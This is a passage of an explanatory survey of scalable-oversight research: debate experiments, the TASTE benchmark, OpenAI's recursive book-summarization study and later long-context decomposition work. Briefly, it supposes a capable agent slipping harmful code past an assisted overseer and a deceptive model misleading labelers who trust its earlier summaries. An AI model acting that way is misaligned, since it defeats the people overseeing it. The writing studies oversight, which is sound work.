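The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

Under the formula, evenly matched players each win half their games, and an overseer needs a lead of about 510 points at the game itself to win 95% of the time. More steps help when the game favors the overseer. Engels and colleagues found that a single step was best when the adversary had the advantage at equal general ability, because every extra step is another chance to lose. This limits Christiano's argument for iterated amplification, that small steps make oversight safe.

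The percentages are poor forecasts. Engels and colleagues ran only single rounds and multiplied the probabilities, although errors at one step of a real chain could make errors at the next more or less likely. Their overseers also did not train anything. In recursive reward modeling, a person makes many judgments about each agent, so one missed flaw need not spoil the agent, though a consistent bias might.

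### Judging alignment research

Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, later led alignment work at OpenAI, where he wanted AI systems to do much of the alignment research and people with AI assistants to evaluate it. Leike argued that such research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it were not, he said, people would be in serious trouble anyway, because they could not convince each other to adopt a good proposal even when a human had come up with it.

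Leike claimed that people with AI assistance would be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Leike did not expect people to reject every bad proposal without that assistance, and was less hopeful about philosophy, where an AI might write a manifesto that is very persuasive and very hard to refute.

The results of *TASTE*, the test of judging safety research proposals, are discouraging for this plan. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored only 60%, and Baig and colleagues found almost all the others statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best at agentic tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the results show no sign that being good at agentic tasks makes a model good at judging proposals.

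This does not refute Leike's claim. The models had to predict which untested proposals experts would prefer, whereas a person evaluating finished research can also look at the results. The models also worked alone, so the test does not show whether they could help a person by pointing out specific flaws. One reader of the results by Baig and colleagues estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

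Models do much better when experiments produce a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models interpreted the results. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Choosing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Still, an AI that is very good at raising a measurable score may be a poor guide to which safety research is worth doing, which is the judgment people would most need help with.

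Later, while at OpenAI, which he left in 2024, Leike said he expected scalable oversight to be a large part of aligning AI systems that are roughly as good as humans at alignment research, but not all of it. He thought developers would also need to study how models generalize from easy tasks to hard ones, interpret what happens inside them, and test them adversarially. He said there had never been good reason to believe that recursive reward modeling, debate or iterated amplification would scale indefinitely. He saw a central uncertainty in whether a capable agent could get harmful code past a motivated person whose assistant is about as capable.

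## OpenAI's book-summarization test and what it showed

In 2021, OpenAI's alignment team, which Leike and Christiano managed, tested both proposals on whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then the company's large language model, to summarize a book piece by piece, and people judged the summaries of the pieces. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), described this as "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

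Wu and colleagues describe the method as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They say it is also a form of recursive reward modeling if the summaries of small parts are seen as help for a person judging the summary of a larger part.

### From passages to a whole book

The GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a program cut each book into passages, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. Each input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give the model some idea of the story so far.

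A typical book produced a tree of about this size:

| Level | Number of summaries | What the model read for each | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 200 | 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Groups of passages | 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Larger sections | 3 | up to 8 group summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | the section summaries | 384 tokens |

The passages total about 120,000 tokens. For the last step, the model read only three summaries of at most 384 tokens each, without any of the book's original text. Together, the summaries were less than 1% of the book's length.

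### How people trained the model

Paid workers, whom Wu and colleagues call labelers, supplied the training signal in two forms.

1. Labelers wrote summaries themselves, and the model learned to imitate them. This is behavioral cloning.
2. Labelers compared summaries that the model had written from the same input. The model then trained on these choices by reward modeling, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

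Above the lowest level, the best available model wrote the input summaries, and the labeler read those instead of the book. Each summary received its own reward, so a passage summary got no credit for improving the summary above it.

Training began with the opening passages of each book, because nobody can sensibly judge a summary of summaries when the summaries it is based on are poor. It then added the first summary that combined those passages' summaries, and finally covered the whole tree of summaries.

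Splitting each book into a tree of smaller tasks saved a lot of labor. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one task from the tree. In the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labelers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

The experiment also gives some support to Leike's assumption that judging is easier than producing. Labelers took 1.8 minutes per comparison of two passage summaries when they did three comparisons at a time, and 6.5 minutes to write a summary. In tests on passages with a smaller model, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two approaches did about equally well, so comparisons became more useful than additional demonstrations only once the model was already fairly good.

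### Ratings by people who had read the books

For the main evaluation, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

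Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% got a 5. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The best model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Reinforcement learning made it significantly better than behavioral cloning alone, but the gain was smaller for a model with 6 billion parameters.

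Five of the six nonfiction books were among the seven with the highest-rated model summaries. This is probably because nonfiction writers tend to state their main points outright, so a summary of a single passage can include them.

Two automatic tests gave mixed results. On BookSum, a set of books with reference summaries, the large models beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. On NarrativeQA, a separate model answered questions about books using only the summaries. It scored 21.6 on one measure, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier system. OpenAI amended its original claim about this test after learning of the earlier work. GPT-3 also answered the NarrativeQA questions extremely well without any summary, presumably because the books were in its training data, so the ratings of summaries of new books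 are much better evidence.

### How errors reached the top

Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any single step did. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulated at each level. The 2018 papers could only discuss error accumulation as a possibility in tasks like this, but here people observed it.

Some errors occurred because a passage couldn't be understood correctly on its own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

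Other errors were omissions. One summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency, although the best-rated summary by the same kind of model opened with it. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss a love or resentment that builds up through small details. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so a major theme of the book can disappear even if no chapter summary contains an obvious mistake.

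Labelers complained most about confusion between characters. *In an Instant*, a novel by Suzanne Redfearn, follows a girl named Finn who dies in a crash and watches over the survivors. In one model summary, the crash kills Finn's best friend, Mo, and Finn's brother belongs to another family. Labelers who had read the novel gave the summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy.

During training, labelers could not have corrected such an error once it was in their input, because Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had just been given. If the lower-level summaries had Mo dying instead of Finn, labelers would have had to mark a summary that repeated the error as accurate and one that correctly named Finn as inaccurate. The reward model would then have learned to score the mistaken summary higher.

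Wu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they would have preferred labelers to judge a summary of the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as help and checking the original text when something looked contradictory or confusing. They gave this up because their models could not take in enough text, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder. The compromise was reasonable in 2021, but it departs from recursive reward modeling in an important way, because the assistant's output replaced the work it was supposed to help a person judge.

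### Feedback on the higher levels did not help

The first group of passages covers about 5% to 7% of a typical book. Models trained on just these passages and the one summary above them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse at every level than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues suggested several reasons. They had done little tuning of the large models because of the cost. Labelers agreed less when the input summaries were incoherent, so the training signal got noisier toward the top of the tree. Only about a third of the training was on passages, which make up most of the tree. But none of this really explains why more data made the last model worse, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

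Feedback on a small and easy part of the task carried over to the rest, which is encouraging. But feedback from the upper levels, where people relied most on the model's earlier work, brought no measurable benefit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that summarizing skill generalizes than that recursive oversight works.

### How far the test reached

The experiment showed that people can give useful feedback on parts of a task that is too long to judge quickly as a whole, and that a model can learn the whole task from that feedback. Nobody had shown this before on a task of this size, but it was a fairly easy test of the 2018 proposals.

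People can summarize a book, though slowly, so Wu and colleagues could check the summaries by paying people to read 40 books. Nobody can make the equivalent check on superhuman work. Without those readers, the researchers would have had only the ratings of single steps, which overstated the quality of the whole-book summaries.

The model also did not have to work out how to split the task, since a text divides easily into consecutive passages. Wu and colleagues contrast this with a research report on ways to fight climate change, where somebody first has to decide which questions to ask. They leave open whether a model could learn to split hard real-world tasks.

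OpenAI's researchers also did not attempt distillation, which would have meant training a single model to map a book straight to a summary. That model would have needed a much larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It would also have saved little computation, because most of the computation went into processing individual passages.

Nothing suggests that the model was trying to mislead anyone. A model that did try could easily deceive labelers who have to treat its earlier summaries as true, so the results are no reassurance about such a model.

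### Models can now read the whole book

The main technical reason for the tree no longer applies, because context windows have grown. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a context window of a million tokens has become standard for leading commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro, nearly 500 times what GPT-3 had. In *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models summarized 150 novels, the longest of which was 488,101 tokens, about four times the length of the typical book above.

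A model that can take in a whole book may still not understand it. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on novels that average over 250,000 tokens, giving a model the full text could work much better than having it search for relevant passages. But most of the 12 models still struggled with the length; Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Newer models may well do better. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Opus 4.8 correctly answered all 176 questions that required combining several facts when it was given the right chapters of a story. It scored about 10 points lower when a memory system chose what it read, because the system did not always find those chapters.

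Splitting can still help when a text is long enough to confuse the reader. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, write the share of the ideal score that a divided system keeps as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The first factor falls when the parts depend on each other, the second when the system combines the partial results badly, and the third when the model makes mistakes on individual parts. The "hand in marriage" error comes mainly from dependence between parts, and a better model cannot fully fix it because the passage does not contain the answer.

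At 128,000 tokens, splitting the text worked as well as or better than reading it all at once for summarization and question answering. It failed at identifying which character was speaking or being referred to in a dialogue, where the clues are spread over the whole text. Xu and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the length at which splitting starts to help is probably greater now.

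They also show why splitting a task well can take thought. Suppose several models each search part of a long list for the second-smallest number. If each reports only the second-smallest number in its part, the right answer may be lost, so each has to report its two smallest. In their system, another model worked this out and rewrote the instructions.

### Letting the model choose how to split

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) goes further and lets the model decide how to decompose the text. The text is stored in a programming environment, outside the model's context window. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, calls itself or a smaller model on those parts, and combines the answers. Recursion depth is the number of levels of these calls.

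They tested this on OOLONG, where a model has to classify nearly every entry in a long text and then count or compare the results. They also tested it on a harder version, where the model has to consider nearly every pair of entries.

| Model and task | Reads directly | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
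| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

More levels of recursion helped GPT-5, and the gain on pairs was very large. Going beyond one level made Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, do worse on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and that deeper recursion spread the problem to the calls below.

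A learned decomposition can beat no decomposition and still be much worse than one with human guidance. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% when it answered directly, 50.6% when it split the problems its own way, and 65.6% when the researchers gave it hints about how to split them. In mathematics, splitting the problems its own way cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while with the hints it scored 32.0%.

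Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with other models, using only 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG when it read the text directly, 60.0% with one level of recursion and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% with one level, but this is weak evidence that recursion helps, because Wang found that in a direct run that scored zero, the model had the right answers but gave them in the wrong format. The Kimi result suggests that recursion may hurt a model that already reads long texts well, though the sample is too small to be sure.

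Errors also spread in systems that do research on the web. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced false claims in such systems back to the earlier false claims they were based on. In agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of these original errors occurred in the first third of the run, early enough for many later steps to build on them.

### Whether this helps people oversee models

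Nearly all of these results come from counting how often a model gave answers the researchers already knew were correct. Nobody had to judge an answer without knowing whether it was right, and nobody used such judgments to train the next model. A model that scores higher on OOLONG is a more useful assistant, but its score does not help a person tell whether its answers are right.

Checking a book summary also still takes people a long time. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, cite an estimate of $200 to $250 per book for checking the claims in summaries, with 10 hours of work on top of the time it takes to read the book. A model that reads the whole book at once may write a better summary, but it leaves no intermediate summaries for a person to inspect. Recursive systems do not necessarily solve this. The models in *Recursive Language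 Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) open a separate context for each subproblem and pass back only the answer, so the model that receives it is in much the same position as the 2021 labelers, who saw a summary but not what it was based on.

Long context windows make the arrangement that Wu and colleagues wanted much more practical, since an assistant can now refer to the whole book while a person judges a summary. Ou and Lapata tested something close to this, though they gave source passages to the model writing the summary, not to a human judge. They checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. When the model simply merged summaries, 59.1% of the claims were correct, compared with 72.7% when key sentences from the book were added at each step. When such sentences replaced the summaries entirely, only 48.8% were correct. One novel is very little evidence, but automatic scores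 on 194 books also favored combining summaries with source sentences over plain merging.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) is probably the work most directly useful for oversight. Its method takes a claim from a final summary and looks for supporting sentences in the summaries one level down, then in the level below that, until it reaches the book. If it stops finding support, the error probably entered in the last summary that backed the claim. A person can check a short trail of sentences instead of reading the book. On 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, the method detected unsupported claims better than the alternatives it was compared with.

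The method would not have caught everything that went wrong in 2021. A language model does the checking, and if it reads only the passage in which somebody asks to marry the heroine, it could make the same mistake as the summarizer. The method also starts from what the final summary says, so it cannot reveal that a summary of Obama's memoir leaves out his presidency.
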